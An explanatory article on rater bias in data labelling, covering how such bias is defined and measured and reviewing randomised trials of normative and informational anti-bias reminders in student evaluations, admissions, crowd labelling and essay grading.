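# Why telling raters to avoid bias rarely removes it, and which labelling protocols have been tried instead

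## What rater bias is and how to measure it

Data labelling, also called annotation or coding, means assigning categories or scores to texts, images or performances so that someone can count them, grade them or train a computer model on them. Much of it takes judgement. For example, a coder might have to decide whether a sentence from an Austrian election manifesto, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", takes a positive stance on immigration, a negative one, or neither. The wording offers little evidence. Adding "We Greens" to the start, or the name of the Freedom Party, which belongs to the populist radical right, doesn't change the policy in the sentence, which is what the coder is supposed to judge. If the coder's answer changes anyway, the label reflects the party's reputation, and a political scientist who later uses such labels to compare the parties will partly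 be measuring the coder's prior beliefs about them.

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, ran that comparison with ten coders and found that, for some parties, the party's name changed the coders' answers. The easiest response is to add a line to the instructions asking coders to disregard the party. Testing whether that line or a more elaborate remedy works requires comparing the size of the bias with and without it, so the bias must first be defined and then measured.

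A rater is a person or an AI model that assigns a label or score to an item. A task is subjective if competent raters can disagree and no outside fact settles the answer; judging whether a post is hateful is the standard example. An irrelevant cue is a feature that should not count under the terms of the task, such as an author's name, party or accent, or the length of a text. Rater bias is a systematic shift in labels that an irrelevant cue causes. The shift has to recur in the same direction, and the cue itself has to produce it. (Green manifestos may well contain more pro-immigration sentences than Freedom Party manifestos do. A coder who marks more Green sentences as positive may simply be reading well.)

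### Noise, disagreement and who decides what counts

Two raters can disagree about an item for reasons that have nothing to do with bias. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a measurement and splits its error into parts. In one example, a rater marks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on the next because of fatigue or distraction. This error is noise, since it has no preferred direction and would probably not repeat on a third try. In another, a rater who lacks medical knowledge gets a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures wrong both times. That reflects a stable difference between people, but it still isn't bias because the rater isn't responding to an irrelevant cue.

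Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. For tasks such as spotting hate speech, Chew and colleagues let the "true" label differ from rater to rater, so two people who disagree about whether a post is hateful may both have reported accurately. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. These can look the same in the labels but need different fixes. For example, more training doesn't help when an item lacks the information the label requires.

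Whether a given shift is bias or an honest difference of view depends on what the labels are for, which the person commissioning them has to decide. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two approaches. The descriptive approach encourages raters to apply their own views, so that the labels record what different people believe. The prescriptive approach has all raters apply one standard, set out in the guidelines. If conservative and liberal raters disagree about whether a post is hateful, a researcher surveying opinion about hate speech would want to record that disagreement, while a social media company applying its content policy would treat it as bias.

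The party names in the Austrian case are also a less clear-cut example of bias than they seem. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) showed Dutch respondents the statement that the Labour Party "says tax system must be changed". Under a strict linguistic definition, the statement contains no stance because it doesn't say how the system should change, so a rater who infers one from the party's reputation has read too much into it. But newspaper readers do use that knowledge, and a researcher studying what they take away from the news may want raters to use it too. Van der Velden and colleagues scored the same answers both ways, although the looser scoring was not in their preregistered plan, and some of their conclusions depended on which scoring they used.

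Authorship can matter in toxicity labelling for a similar reason. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, point out that readers interpret a reclaimed slur very differently depending on who is speaking and who is listening. Letting raters consider the author's identity gives them evidence about such posts, but they may also rely on stereotypes. A project can defend a rule that allows or forbids this, but it has to specify which, because raters told only to "avoid bias" can't know which features to ignore.

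### A simple model of a score

For a task with a numerical scale, one line of arithmetic separates the quantities:

score = quality + rater's severity + bias × cue + noise

Quality is the item's standing on whatever raters are judging. Severity is the rater's tendency to score all items low or high, so it is negative for a strict rater and positive for a lenient one. The cue is 1 if the irrelevant feature is present and 0 if it is absent, so the bias is the number of scale points that the feature adds or subtracts. Noise covers all unstable variation and averages zero. The model resembles Chew and colleagues' model, but they fold a rater's ideological leanings into a general term for stable personal tendencies. Giving the cue its own term separates raters who are hard on everybody from those who are hard only on some people, a distinction that project managers need.

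Averaging the scores of several independent raters reduces noise but not shared bias. If the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average of 25 ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2, and with 100 ratings it falls to 0.1. Severity also tends to cancel, provided that strict and lenient raters balance out or that every rater sees both kinds of item in the same proportion. But a shared bias of 0.3, which noise hides when there is only one rater, is still 0.3 after 100 ratings, so the average is a precise estimate of the wrong number. If raters differ in their biases, the bias of the average approaches the mean bias of the pool, which is zero only if opposite biases offset each other.

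Majority voting can make things worse. Suppose a cue pushes raters so strongly that each of five independent raters has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong label. The majority is wrong if three, four or all five of them are wrong, and those probabilities are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. They add up to 68%. With 25 raters the figure is 85%, and with 101 it is 98%. The same arithmetic works in the project's favour when each rater is more often right than wrong: at a 40% error rate, five raters bring the majority's error down to 32%. A vote amplifies whatever the typical rater does. (Statistical methods that weight raters by their estimated reliability are cleverer than a vote, but they too have trouble when the whole pool leans one way.)

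High agreement between raters is weak evidence that their labels are correct. Suppose each rater in a two-label task has a 10% chance of error. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). If a shared bias raises each rater's chance of error to 90%, they still agree 82% of the time. Coefficients that correct for chance agreement don't help, because they are calculated from the same labels, without reference to the right answer. Harvey and colleagues use measurement theory to make the general point that agreement bears on reliability, which is whether a measurement would come out the same again, rather than validity, which is whether it is correct. Raters who share a flawed assumption can be very reliable. Van der Velden and colleagues use the term "annotator sample bias" for the shared bias that arises when a project recruits raters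 with similar backgrounds.

High agreement between raters does not show that their labels are unbiased. Röttger and colleagues gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. One group answered from personal feeling, one received a short definition of hate speech, and one received detailed guidelines. Agreement within the groups, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.20, 0.15 and 0.78 respectively. The detailed guidelines got raters to apply a common standard, but the experiment did not measure whether that standard was biased. If the guidelines had contained a slant against some dialect, careful raters would all have reproduced it, and agreement would have been just as high.

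### The matched-cue test

The most direct way to measure the bias term is a matched-cue test, in which raters label identical items but are randomly assigned different cues. Quality cannot explain a difference in labels because the items are identical, and random assignment puts similar proportions of strict and lenient raters in every condition. The remaining difference is the bias, plus noise that shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

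For the party-label experiment, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer took 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian manifestos. They removed party names, references to neighbouring sentences and gender-sensitive language (which could have hinted at the author). They then prepared five versions of each statement, four attributed to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the Freedom Party respectively, and one with no party named. Each of the ten coders labelled a randomly chosen version of all 200 statements, which yielded 2,000 labels. The original texts in the online appendix show that the sentence about a "modern and objective" policy came from the Greens, but a coder was just as likely to see it under the Freedom Party's name.

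The bias appeared even though the coders had written instructions. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), which repeated the experiment with AI models, reprints those instructions. They listed examples of positive messages, such as approval of immigration or appreciation of other cultures, and of negative ones, such as demands for less immigration or for preferential treatment of Austrians in the labour market.

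Because the labels are three ordered categories rather than a numerical scale, the analysis uses ordered logistic regression, which estimates how much a cue multiplies the odds of a more positive label. In the results that Vallejo Vera and Driggers reproduce, the coefficient for the Greens is 0.96, which means the odds are about 2.6 times as high as for the same statement with no party name. The coefficient for the Freedom Party is −0.75, which cuts the odds roughly in half. The original article's abstract states the Freedom Party result the other way round, but the coefficients make the direction clear. The estimates for the two mainstream parties are −0.01 and 0.01, with a standard error of 0.20. An effect that raised or lowered the odds by about a third would still fit the data, so coders may not have been neutral about those parties.

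Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders rely on the party name when a statement is ambiguous. This is plausible, since a coder with nothing else to go on has to use something, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the party effect itself. In the appendix, none of the terms that would let the party effect grow with ambiguity is statistically significant. And even if the party name influenced coders equally on every statement, it would change more labels among borderline statements, because a smaller influence is enough to move those into another category.

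The design has three limits. The two thousand labels came from only ten people, and another ten might respond to party names more strongly or less. The test also detects only bias triggered by the cue the experimenter varied. Finally, the swap must not change the quality of the item, which is easy to ensure with a name but hard with some other cues. Rewriting a post from African American English into standard English changes words and perhaps tone, and lengthening an essay usually adds content. In such cases it makes sense to check first, with readers who know both dialects or graders who know the subject, that the two versions deserve the same label.

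### Comparing groups of raters

The second common way to measure rater bias is to give the same items to different kinds of rater and compare their labels. This is often used when nobody can produce matched items, or when the concern is more about the raters than about any single feature of the text. The study by Sap and colleagues is a good example because it measured raters' beliefs as well as their demographic groups.

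In one study, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts contained vulgar words, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. Each post was chosen to fit only one category. The participants then answered questionnaires about their politics and attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs. A second study by the same researchers was closer to an ordinary labelling project, with 173 raters and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post.

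The strongest links were for the anti-Black posts. The higher people scored on the racist-beliefs scale, the less racist they rated those posts. The correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between raters in their average score, a large share for a questionnaire. More conservative raters also rated those posts as less racist (−0.44). In contrast, people with higher racist-beliefs scores rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist. That correlation was only 0.09 in the first study, less than 1% of the variation, but in the second study, conservative raters also gave such posts higher scores for both offensiveness and racism. White and Black raters did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

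Under the rating model, group A's average score minus group B's on items without the cue is the difference in their severity. On items with the cue, the gap is the difference in severity plus the difference in bias. Subtracting the first gap from the second leaves A's bias minus B's bias. Leniency alone would not explain the reversal in Sap and colleagues' data, because merely lenient raters would have given lower scores to everything, and these raters gave lower scores to one kind of post and higher scores to another.

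A difference between two groups' ratings does not show how biased either group is. If group A scores a set of posts half a point above group B, A may be overrating them, B may be underrating them, or both may be off by different amounts. Finding out requires a written standard with expert labels, or a matched-cue test within each group. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the study by Sap and colleagues was descriptive, because it deliberately asked for perceptions and did not define toxicity. It therefore had no fixed standard by which a rating could be wrong. Sap and colleagues accordingly use "bias" for any skew or variation in the labels as well as for harmful misjudgements, and they leave open whose perspective a toxicity detector should adopt. A labelling project could reasonably assume, as many readers will, that people who endorse racist beliefs are poor judges of racism, but that is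 an assumption about the standard, and a correlation between raters' beliefs and their labels does not establish it.

A group comparison can't show what causes the gap either, because beliefs aren't randomly assigned, and people who differ in their beliefs also differ in age, region, schooling and much else.

Comparing rater groups also misses any bias that the groups share equally. Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, asked 98 raters, balanced across seven ethnic groups and two sexes, to guess people's incomes from portrait photographs. The raters' own ethnicity affected the guesses somewhat, but the ethnicity of the person in the picture had a larger effect, and the analysis found no reliable sign that this effect varied with the rater's ethnicity. A project that saw modest gaps between its rater groups and responded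 by recruiting a more diverse team would have kept most of the problem. However, the photographs showed real people who differed in age, appearance and actual income, with only four portraits for each combination of ethnicity and sex, so it is unclear from this study how much of the effect was due to stereotypes.

Expected differences between groups of raters sometimes do not appear. Van der Velden and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people each in the Netherlands and the United States to test whether raters who were ideologically further from a party misread its statements more often. Overall, distance made almost no difference. The Dutch estimate was about 0.2 percentage points per step of distance on a 0–10 left–right scale, in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. Vague statements produced some small differences, but these did not match across the two countries. Respondents of all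 leanings got most of the clearly worded statements right.

### Testing whether a remedy works

Testing a remedy for a bias requires a different and far more expensive experiment than measuring the bias. The experimenter randomly assigns raters to the old or new protocol, and randomly assigns the cues within each. This gives four cells, one with the cue and one without it for each protocol. The cue effect under each protocol is the difference between its two cells, and the effect of the remedy is the difference between those two differences.

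Each subtraction adds noise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, every rater gives one rating, and the experimenter wants the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. To detect a bias of 0.3 takes about 174 ratings in each of two arms, or some 350 in all. To show that a new protocol halves that bias, the experiment has to detect a change of 0.15 from four noisy averages. The required number per cell is

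4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 1,400

which comes to about 5,600 ratings in all, sixteen times as many as the first experiment needed. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the same factor in general form. The standard error doubles and the effect of interest is half as large, so the ratio between them is four times worse, and sample size grows with the square of that ratio.

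The cost depends heavily on how good the remedy is:

| Share of a 0.3 bias that the new protocol removes | Ratings per cell | Ratings in all |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 350 | 1,400 |
| 70% | 710 | 2,850 |
| Half | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| A quarter | 5,600 | 22,300 |

Few experiments on labelling protocols come near the lower rows of the table. If a remedy truly halves the bias, a trial with 174 ratings in each of the four cells, which many people would consider respectable, has only about a 17% chance of a significant result. Even if the estimate exactly matches the true effect, the 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.45, so the data are consistent both with a remedy that eliminates the bias and with one that increases it by half. Small trials therefore often can't show whether a remedy works. Publishing only the successes also makes remedies look more effective than they are, because an estimate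 in a trial of this size has to reach about 0.30, twice the true effect, to be significant. By Gelman's calculation, splitting the original 350 ratings among the four cells lowers the chance of a significant result to 10%, and the significant estimates then overstate the true effect more than threefold on average.

Such trials can look conclusive when researchers find a significant effect in one condition but not the other, and infer from this alone that the conditions differ. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this common mistake among the reasons so many underpowered studies seem to work. Suppose the cue effect is 0.30 under the old protocol and 0.20 under the new one, with 174 ratings per cell. The first effect is significant and the second narrowly misses significance. The change is only 0.10, with a standard error of 0.15, so it could easily be due to chance and doesn't show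 that the new protocol eliminated the bias. The estimated change in the cue effect, with its interval, is therefore the number to look for in any report on a remedy.

A study needs fewer raters if each one labels many items, because a rater's general severity cancels out when their own labels are compared with each other, and random noise averages out. But a handful of raters is still a small sample. Raters can't unread an instruction, so the cleanest design assigns each rater to only one protocol. Comparing protocols then means comparing groups of people, who may differ in how strongly they respond to the cue. If Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had used their experiment to test a remedy, they would have compared five coders with five others, and one unusually partisan coder could have decided the outcome, however many labels they collected.

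It also helps to record more than the cue effect. A protocol that frightens raters into marking every statement "neutral" reduces measured bias to zero and raises agreement to 100%, but makes the labels useless. A trial can catch this by including items whose correct label is not in doubt and checking that raters on the new protocol still tell them apart.

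## What happened when raters were told to avoid bias

A reminder is an added sentence or paragraph that asks raters to avoid bias, while the items, questions and scale stay the same. A normative reminder states only that bias is wrong and that raters should avoid it. An informational reminder also describes the bias researchers have found, including who showed it and in which direction. In the Austrian manifesto task, a normative reminder might ask coders to judge each statement on its content, whichever party wrote it. An informational one would add that earlier coders rated the same statements as friendlier to immigration when the Greens' name was on them.

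Many of the randomised trials of such reminders come from universities, where students score their teachers at the end of a course. The students are the raters, the teachers are the items, and the teacher's gender is an irrelevant cue. Universities often use the scores to decide promotion and tenure, so bias can lead to someone losing a job. Good evidence shows that gender sometimes affects the scores. *Implicit Bias in Student Evaluations*, the plan by Genetin, Chen and colleagues for a trial at Ohio State University, describes an earlier experiment in which the assistant instructors of an online course worked under both a male and a female identity. Students gave the male identity higher ratings, whatever the instructor's actual gender. But *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching* (Ayllón and Zamora, 2025) cites recent studies in Sweden, Denmark and Mexico that found no gender bias,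 so a trial can easily take place somewhere with little bias to remove.

Most of these trials randomise the reminder among students in the same course. A teacher's quality then cancels out of the comparison, and the change in female teachers' scores minus the change in male teachers' scores is the change in gender bias. The initial bias remains unknown, because the trials can't present identical teaching under different names, as a matched-cue test would. If women score 0.2 points below men at some university, the gap may come from bias or from a difference in teaching, so a reminder that closes it may make the ratings more accurate or less.

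### The Iowa State trial

*Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching* (Peterson, Biederman and colleagues, 2019) reports the trial that several later ones copied. It covered four large introductory courses at Iowa State University, two in biology and two in American politics. In each subject, a woman taught one course and a man taught the other, and all four teachers were white. Within each course, a random half of the students received the department's usual survey, and the rest received the same survey with a short text added.

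The text began with an explanation of how student evaluations are used in the yearly review of teachers. Students then read that "unconscious and unintentional biases" about race and gender often influence evaluations, and that women and instructors of colour get lower ratings than white men even when the teaching is no different. The text ended with a request to "make an effort to resist stereotypes about professors" and to think about the assignments, textbook and in-class material instead of the instructor's appearance. It therefore combined an informational reminder about bias with a statement of what was at stake and advice on what to consider.

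On a five-point scale, students who read the text rated the two women 0.41 points higher overall, 0.30 points higher for teaching effectiveness and 0.51 points higher for their courses than students who didn't. For the two men, the differences were 0.04, 0.03 and 0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Peterson and colleagues note that the gain for women is about as large as the gender bias found in earlier experiments, roughly half a point. The one-paragraph text therefore appeared to have removed the whole bias.

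The trial gives stronger evidence about female teachers' scores than about the gap between women and men. On the overall rating, women gained 0.37 points more than men, but only 89 students rated a male teacher, while 159 rated a female one. The reported t-values imply a standard error of about 0.23 for that difference, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. The evidence for a difference is stronger on the course rating, where the effect for women exceeds the effect for men by about 2.4 standard errors in models that treat the scale as ordered categories. For teaching effectiveness, the effect is not significant in the same models, even for women.

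Peterson and colleagues suspected that male students had responded most. Male students' ratings of the women rose significantly on two of the three questions, and female students' ratings didn't, but the difference between male and female students was not significant.

It is also unclear whether the higher scores were fairer, because the trial had no independent measure of how well the two women taught. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that students may have overcompensated, adding points to offset the harshness they expected from their classmates. They also suspect that the text worked partly because it was unusual, in which case its effect would fade once every survey included it.

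### Attempts to repeat it

The Ohio State trial was a much larger test of nearly the same text. In spring 2021, around 400 instructors signed up, with 849 classes and almost 25,000 students. Genetin and colleagues expected a final sample of about 14,000 students, because many never fill in the survey and others use a mobile app that couldn't display the added text. They split the Iowa State text into its parts. One group of students read only about the stakes, meaning that evaluations are used in promotion and tenure decisions. A second read only the passage on bias, which was identical to Iowa State's except for the university's name. A third read both, and a fourth read neither.

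In *Mitigating implicit bias in student evaluations*, Genetin, Chen and colleagues (2022) report that neither text that mentioned bias had a significant effect on scores. The combined text is the closest to the Iowa State original, so this is the most direct failure to replicate it. The passage on stakes alone did raise the scores of instructors from racial and ethnic minorities. But if mentioning the stakes were enough to raise those scores, the combined text should have raised them too, because it also mentioned the stakes. The plan called for comparisons by the teacher's gender, race, age, department and career track, and with that many comparisons, one or two significant results are likely to occur by chance.

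The combined text also changed how likely students were to complete the survey, by amounts that varied with the gender and ethnicity of both student and teacher. If raters are free to abandon a task, adding a reminder can therefore shift average scores by changing who answers, even if nobody judges any differently.

In a trial at the University of British Columbia, the results leaned in the opposite direction from the one intended. Lockwood, Vásquez Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Two Nudges to Reduce Racial and Gender Bias in Student Evaluations*, added texts to the midterm evaluations of 30 instructors, which 919 students completed. One group read a text, modelled on Iowa State's, that described how evaluations affect careers and the evidence of racial and gender bias, and directed students to resist stereotypes. A second group was asked to commit in advance to a "fair and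 honest" evaluation. A third group got both, and a timer kept students from clicking past the page for 10 to 20 seconds.

When students read no added text, instructors who were women, gender-diverse or from a minority averaged 4.21 out of 5, and white men averaged 4.05. Among students who read about bias, the first group averaged 4.06 and white men 4.11. The gap moved 0.21 points in white men's favour, the opposite of what Lockwood and colleagues had predicted, though a shift of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The advance commitment produced almost the same numbers, but both comparisons use the same control group, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first. An unusually high average in the control group would make every text look harmful.

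The British Columbia result is weak evidence about how reminders affect biased raters, because these students showed no sign of the expected bias to start with. Two earlier studies at the same campus had also found no practically important gender gap in the scores. Only nine of the 30 instructors were white men, so their average was uncertain too. Lockwood and colleagues rightly call the trial inconclusive.

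In Australia, a similar reminder raised some ratings and lowered others. Kim, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias intervention messaging in student evaluations of teaching*, adapted the Iowa State text for science courses at the University of New South Wales, replacing race with language background. Students read that women and staff from non-English-speaking backgrounds get lower ratings than men from English-speaking backgrounds. Male students who read this gave women higher ratings than male students who hadn't read it did. Female students who read it gave lower ratings to men whose first language was English, and their ratings of the other groups didn't change detectably. When a second analysis grouped teachers by ethnicity instead of language, female students who read the text also rated non-white women higher, but this result was based on only 32 ratings of non-white teachers.

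Kim and colleagues describe the outcome as a smaller gap between groups of teachers, and note that there is no true score to check individual ratings against. But their control group gives some reason to doubt that the female students were correcting a bias. Among female students who saw no message, ratings of women and of teachers with another first language did not differ detectably from ratings of English-speaking men. The message seems to have created a gap among female students. The evidence for either shift is thin. Only 185 volunteers took part, about 4% of those invited, and male students supplied 80 of the 281 ratings. Kim and colleagues also counted an effect as significant if a 90% interval excluded zero, which is a looser standard than usual.

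The most recent replication, *Replication of an Intervention to Mitigate Gender Bias in Student Evaluations* (Mitchem, Rupnow and Jaeger, 2025), extended the Iowa State idea to a whole department of biological sciences, testing an anti-bias statement for three semesters. Women's scores sometimes improved but often did not change, and the kinds of written comments students left were mostly unaffected. These inconsistent results could mean that the statement worked only with some teachers or classes, or that its true effect was close to zero and a few comparisons came out positive by chance.

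### Normative and informational emails at a French university

None of these trials compared an informational reminder with a normative one. *Reducing discrimination in the field* (Boring and Philippe, 2021) made that comparison at a selective French university with seven campuses in different cities. An earlier study there had found that students, especially male students, favoured male teachers. Every first-year student had to complete the evaluations, so selective response, which complicates the Ohio State result, was hardly an issue.

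About a week into the three-week evaluation period, the university's gender equality officer emailed half the students on five of the campuses. Students on three of these campuses got a normative version, which told them that their evaluations "must exclusively focus on the quality of the teaching", without regard to the instructor's gender, age or ethnicity, and that the aim was to keep stereotypes from lowering women's scores. Students on the other two of the five got the same paragraph, preceded by the earlier study's findings, with a graph and a link to the study. In that study, given the same grades, a female teacher had a 30% chance of an "excellent" from students of either sex, while a male teacher had a 33% chance from female students and 42% from male students. Students on the two remaining campuses got no email.

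About a fifth of the evaluations were already in when the emails went out, so Boring and Philippe could compare the change in scores on each group of emailed campuses with the change on the control campuses, which received no email. Scores ran from 1 to 4. After the informational email, women's scores rose by 0.30 points relative to the control campuses (95% interval 0.08 to 0.52), and men's rose by a negligible 0.04. After the normative email, women's scores rose by 0.13 and men's by 0.10, but neither increase was statistically significant.

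This study did test the change in the gap directly. The informational email shifted it by 0.28 points in women's favour and the normative one by 0.02, and the two effects differed significantly (p = 0.03). On the informational campuses, the gap fell from 0.19 points to 0.10. The effect also seemed to last into the spring semester, when students rated mostly different teachers in different courses, which makes it less likely that they were only complying with the email on the day.

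This result is the best evidence that giving raters information about bias does more than only urging them to avoid it, but it depends more on comparing campuses than on comparing students. On the informational campuses, students who hadn't received the email changed their ratings of women at least as much as those who had (0.35 points against 0.26). Boring and Philippe attribute this to conversation: students recalled long debates about the email, and a feminist group posted the study on Facebook. If so, the treatment was a campus-wide debate about bias, which a data-labelling firm could not count on if its raters work alone at home. Something else that happened on those two campuses at about the same time could also explain the change. This is less likely, though still possible, because scores there showed no such change the previous year.

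The campuses also differed before the emails went out. Women scored clearly below men on the two informational campuses. On the three normative ones there was no clear gap, and male students had been giving women slightly higher scores than men (2.96 against 2.85). Boring and Philippe acknowledge that the informational email may have done better simply because there was more bias to reduce on those campuses. The estimate for the normative email is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.27 to 0.32, so the comparison with the control campuses doesn't show that the normative email had no effect.

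### Two videos in Girona

At the University of Girona in Spain, Ayllón and Zamora found that telling raters exactly what the bias is and who has it didn't work, although the French findings suggest it should. Their experiment included all 14,164 students due to evaluate their teachers in spring 2024. They assigned students individually to one of three groups, which avoids the problem of comparing campuses. Two groups received an email from the vice-rector with a link to a one-minute video, and the third received nothing.

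Both videos used text and neutral icons without a voice, which would have sounded male or female. In both, students read instructions to concentrate on the teaching and disregard the professor's gender, appearance, age, origin and language. In the first video, they also read that implicit bias exists, that people are not conscious of it and that students should avoid it. This counts as a normative reminder because it included no finding about who is biased against whom. In the second, they read that women get lower scores for teaching of the same quality and that this "often arises from male students".

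Students sent the first video rated men 0.069 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the control group did. They rated women 0.027 points lower, which could be chance. Ayllón and Zamora conclude that the video narrowed the gap between men's and women's ratings. The difference of 0.042 points is about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two estimates are independent, so the narrowing is less certain than the fall in men's scores. If real, it is nearly as large as the gap at Girona in earlier semesters, which was 0.046 points.

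The second video, which was about bias against women, had no detectable effect on the average score of either men or women. But male students sent the video marked women 0.128 points lower than male students in the control group did, while female students marked them 0.011 points higher. Those two responses differ by well over two standard errors. The drop came mainly from the faculties of nursing and of education and psychology, where male students fill in fewer than a fifth as many questionnaires as female students. Ayllón and Zamora interpret the drop as backlash from men who resented the accusation.

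Most students never watched the videos. YouTube counted 1,238 views, and 9,433 students had been sent a link. Even if every view came from a student who went on to fill in a survey, only 40% of the reminded students in the data had seen their video. If the videos affected only those who watched, the effects on them were at least two and a half times the averages, or about 0.17 points off men's scores for the first video. That is still far less than the half point at Iowa State. The low viewing rate is realistic, though. People skip instructions, and a remedy that depends on their reading one more paragraph loses much of its effect when they do.

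### Warnings in selection, labelling and grading tasks

An admissions experiment is closer to data labelling than student ratings of teachers are, because students have known the teacher for months, while labellers usually know only what is on the screen. In *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias*, Axt, Casola and Nosek (2019) asked people to choose members of an honour society on the basis of academic credentials. The applicants also differed in physical attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group, neither of which should have counted. The researchers ran seven preregistered studies with more than 7,000 participants, which makes this a more precise test of reminders than most.

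Asking participants to avoid one named bias reduced that bias slightly but reliably. Axt and colleagues put the effect at r = 0.095, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation, or less than 1% of the variation between participants. The bias that the request didn't mention hardly changed, so people asked to disregard looks still favoured members of their own group. Lockwood and colleagues note in their summary of the research that the effect was inconsistent when the request listed several biases or referred to bias only vaguely. An experiment in Axt's dissertation, *The Impact of Awareness on Reducing Social Bias in Behavior*, had a similar result to the single-bias requests, with four different interventions each reducing the favouritism towards attractive applicants.

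Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019), in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, tested reminders on data labelling itself. Crowd workers judged whether statements about controversial topics were neutral or opinionated. Workers with strong views on a topic tended to give biased labels, and experienced workers were no better at setting their own opinions aside. The researchers tried a reminder to be aware of one's bias, nudges tailored to the individual worker, and a request to think about how other people would answer, and they reported less bias. The last goes beyond a reminder because it changes the question the rater answers. The study measured how far labels followed the workers' own opinions, so its results don't carry over directly to bias caused by cues in the item, such as an author's name.

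Industrial and social psychologists had tested warnings against the halo effect decades earlier. The halo effect is the tendency of one overall impression to influence every separate score, so that a manager who likes an employee also rates that employee as punctual, or a grader put off by poor spelling also marks down the argument. Borman (1975) had managers rate written descriptions of employees' performance before and after a short explanation of the effect. Afterwards, their separate scores were less correlated but no more accurate. A lower correlation therefore does not by itself show that the halo effect has weakened. Raters can lower it just by spreading out their marks, which adds error if the employee really is both punctual and thorough.

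Wetzel, Wilson and Kort (1981) found that people who had learned about the halo effect in advance still showed it (*The halo effect revisited: Forewarned is not forearmed*).

A warning did help when it named the feature that was biasing scores. Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Don't just judge the spelling!*, first showed that inserting spelling errors into English essays lowered trainee teachers' scores on almost every other aspect of the writing. The researchers varied the errors experimentally, which made this close to a matched-cue test. In a second study, they warned some participants about this bias, and those participants' scores for the other aspects depended less on spelling. Spelling errors are easy to see and the graders had a separate scale for recording them, whereas a rater trying to disregard a teacher's gender has neither advantage.

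Courts also use reminders, as instructions that a judge reads to the jury. Elek and Hannaford-Agor (2014) gave mock jurors an instruction about implicit bias, in a case where they varied race, and found no significant effect on the jurors' judgements. But the jurors who didn't hear the instruction hadn't shown the expected racial bias, so, as at British Columbia, the null result doesn't show whether the wording would have worked on people who were biased.

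### Does specific information work better than exhortation?

The table groups the trials by type of reminder. For the student evaluations, it gives changes in points relative to students who got no reminder. The scale had four points in France and five in the other trials with figures.

| Kind of reminder | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normative, bias in general or several biases | Axt and colleagues | No consistent reduction |
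| Normative, several cues listed | Ayllón and Zamora, first video | Women −0.03, men −0.07 |
| Normative, mainly about gender | Boring and Philippe, first email | Women +0.13, men +0.10, neither significant |
| Normative, one cue named | Axt and colleagues | Small, reliable reduction for that cue only |
| Warning about halo in general | Borman | Less halo, no gain in accuracy |
| Warning about halo in general | Wetzel, Wilson and Kort | Halo persisted |
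| Warning about spelling errors | Jansen and colleagues | Less bias |
| Awareness reminder | Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju | Less bias reported |
| Implicit-bias instruction to jurors | Elek and Hannaford-Agor | No effect, but no initial bias |
| Informational | Peterson and colleagues | Women +0.41, men +0.04 |
| Informational | Genetin and colleagues | No significant effect |
| Informational | Lockwood and colleagues | Women and minorities −0.15, white men +0.06, change in gap not significant |
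| Informational | Kim and colleagues | Male students raised women's scores; female students lowered those of English-speaking men |
| Informational | Mitchem and colleagues | Sometimes higher scores for women, often no effect |
| Informational, with local figures | Boring and Philippe, second email | Women +0.30, men +0.04 |
| Informational, male students named | Ayllón and Zamora, second video | No average effect; male students marked women 0.13 lower |

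The two largest gains, at Iowa State and in France, both followed informational reminders, but that doesn't show that facts work better than exhortation. Five of the informational trials used versions of a single text, and their results ranged from a large gain for women to a slight and uncertain loss. If the information were decisive, nearly identical wording should have produced more similar results. The university, the teachers who volunteered, the size of the initial bias and chance evidently matter at least as much. Chance probably inflated the Iowa State figure in particular, because a trial of 248 evaluations can only reach significance with a large estimate.

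Comparisons within one study are more informative than comparisons across rows, but the two that compare a normative reminder with an informational one contradict each other. In France, the informational email worked better. In Girona, where students were individually assigned, the normative video moved the gap slightly in women's favour and the informational one didn't. Neither study isolates the effect of information. The French informational email was also longer, included a graph and started a public argument, while the Girona informational video singled out male students without giving them any figures. Blame alone can't explain the backlash in Girona, because the French email also blamed male students, and their ratings of women were the ones that rose.

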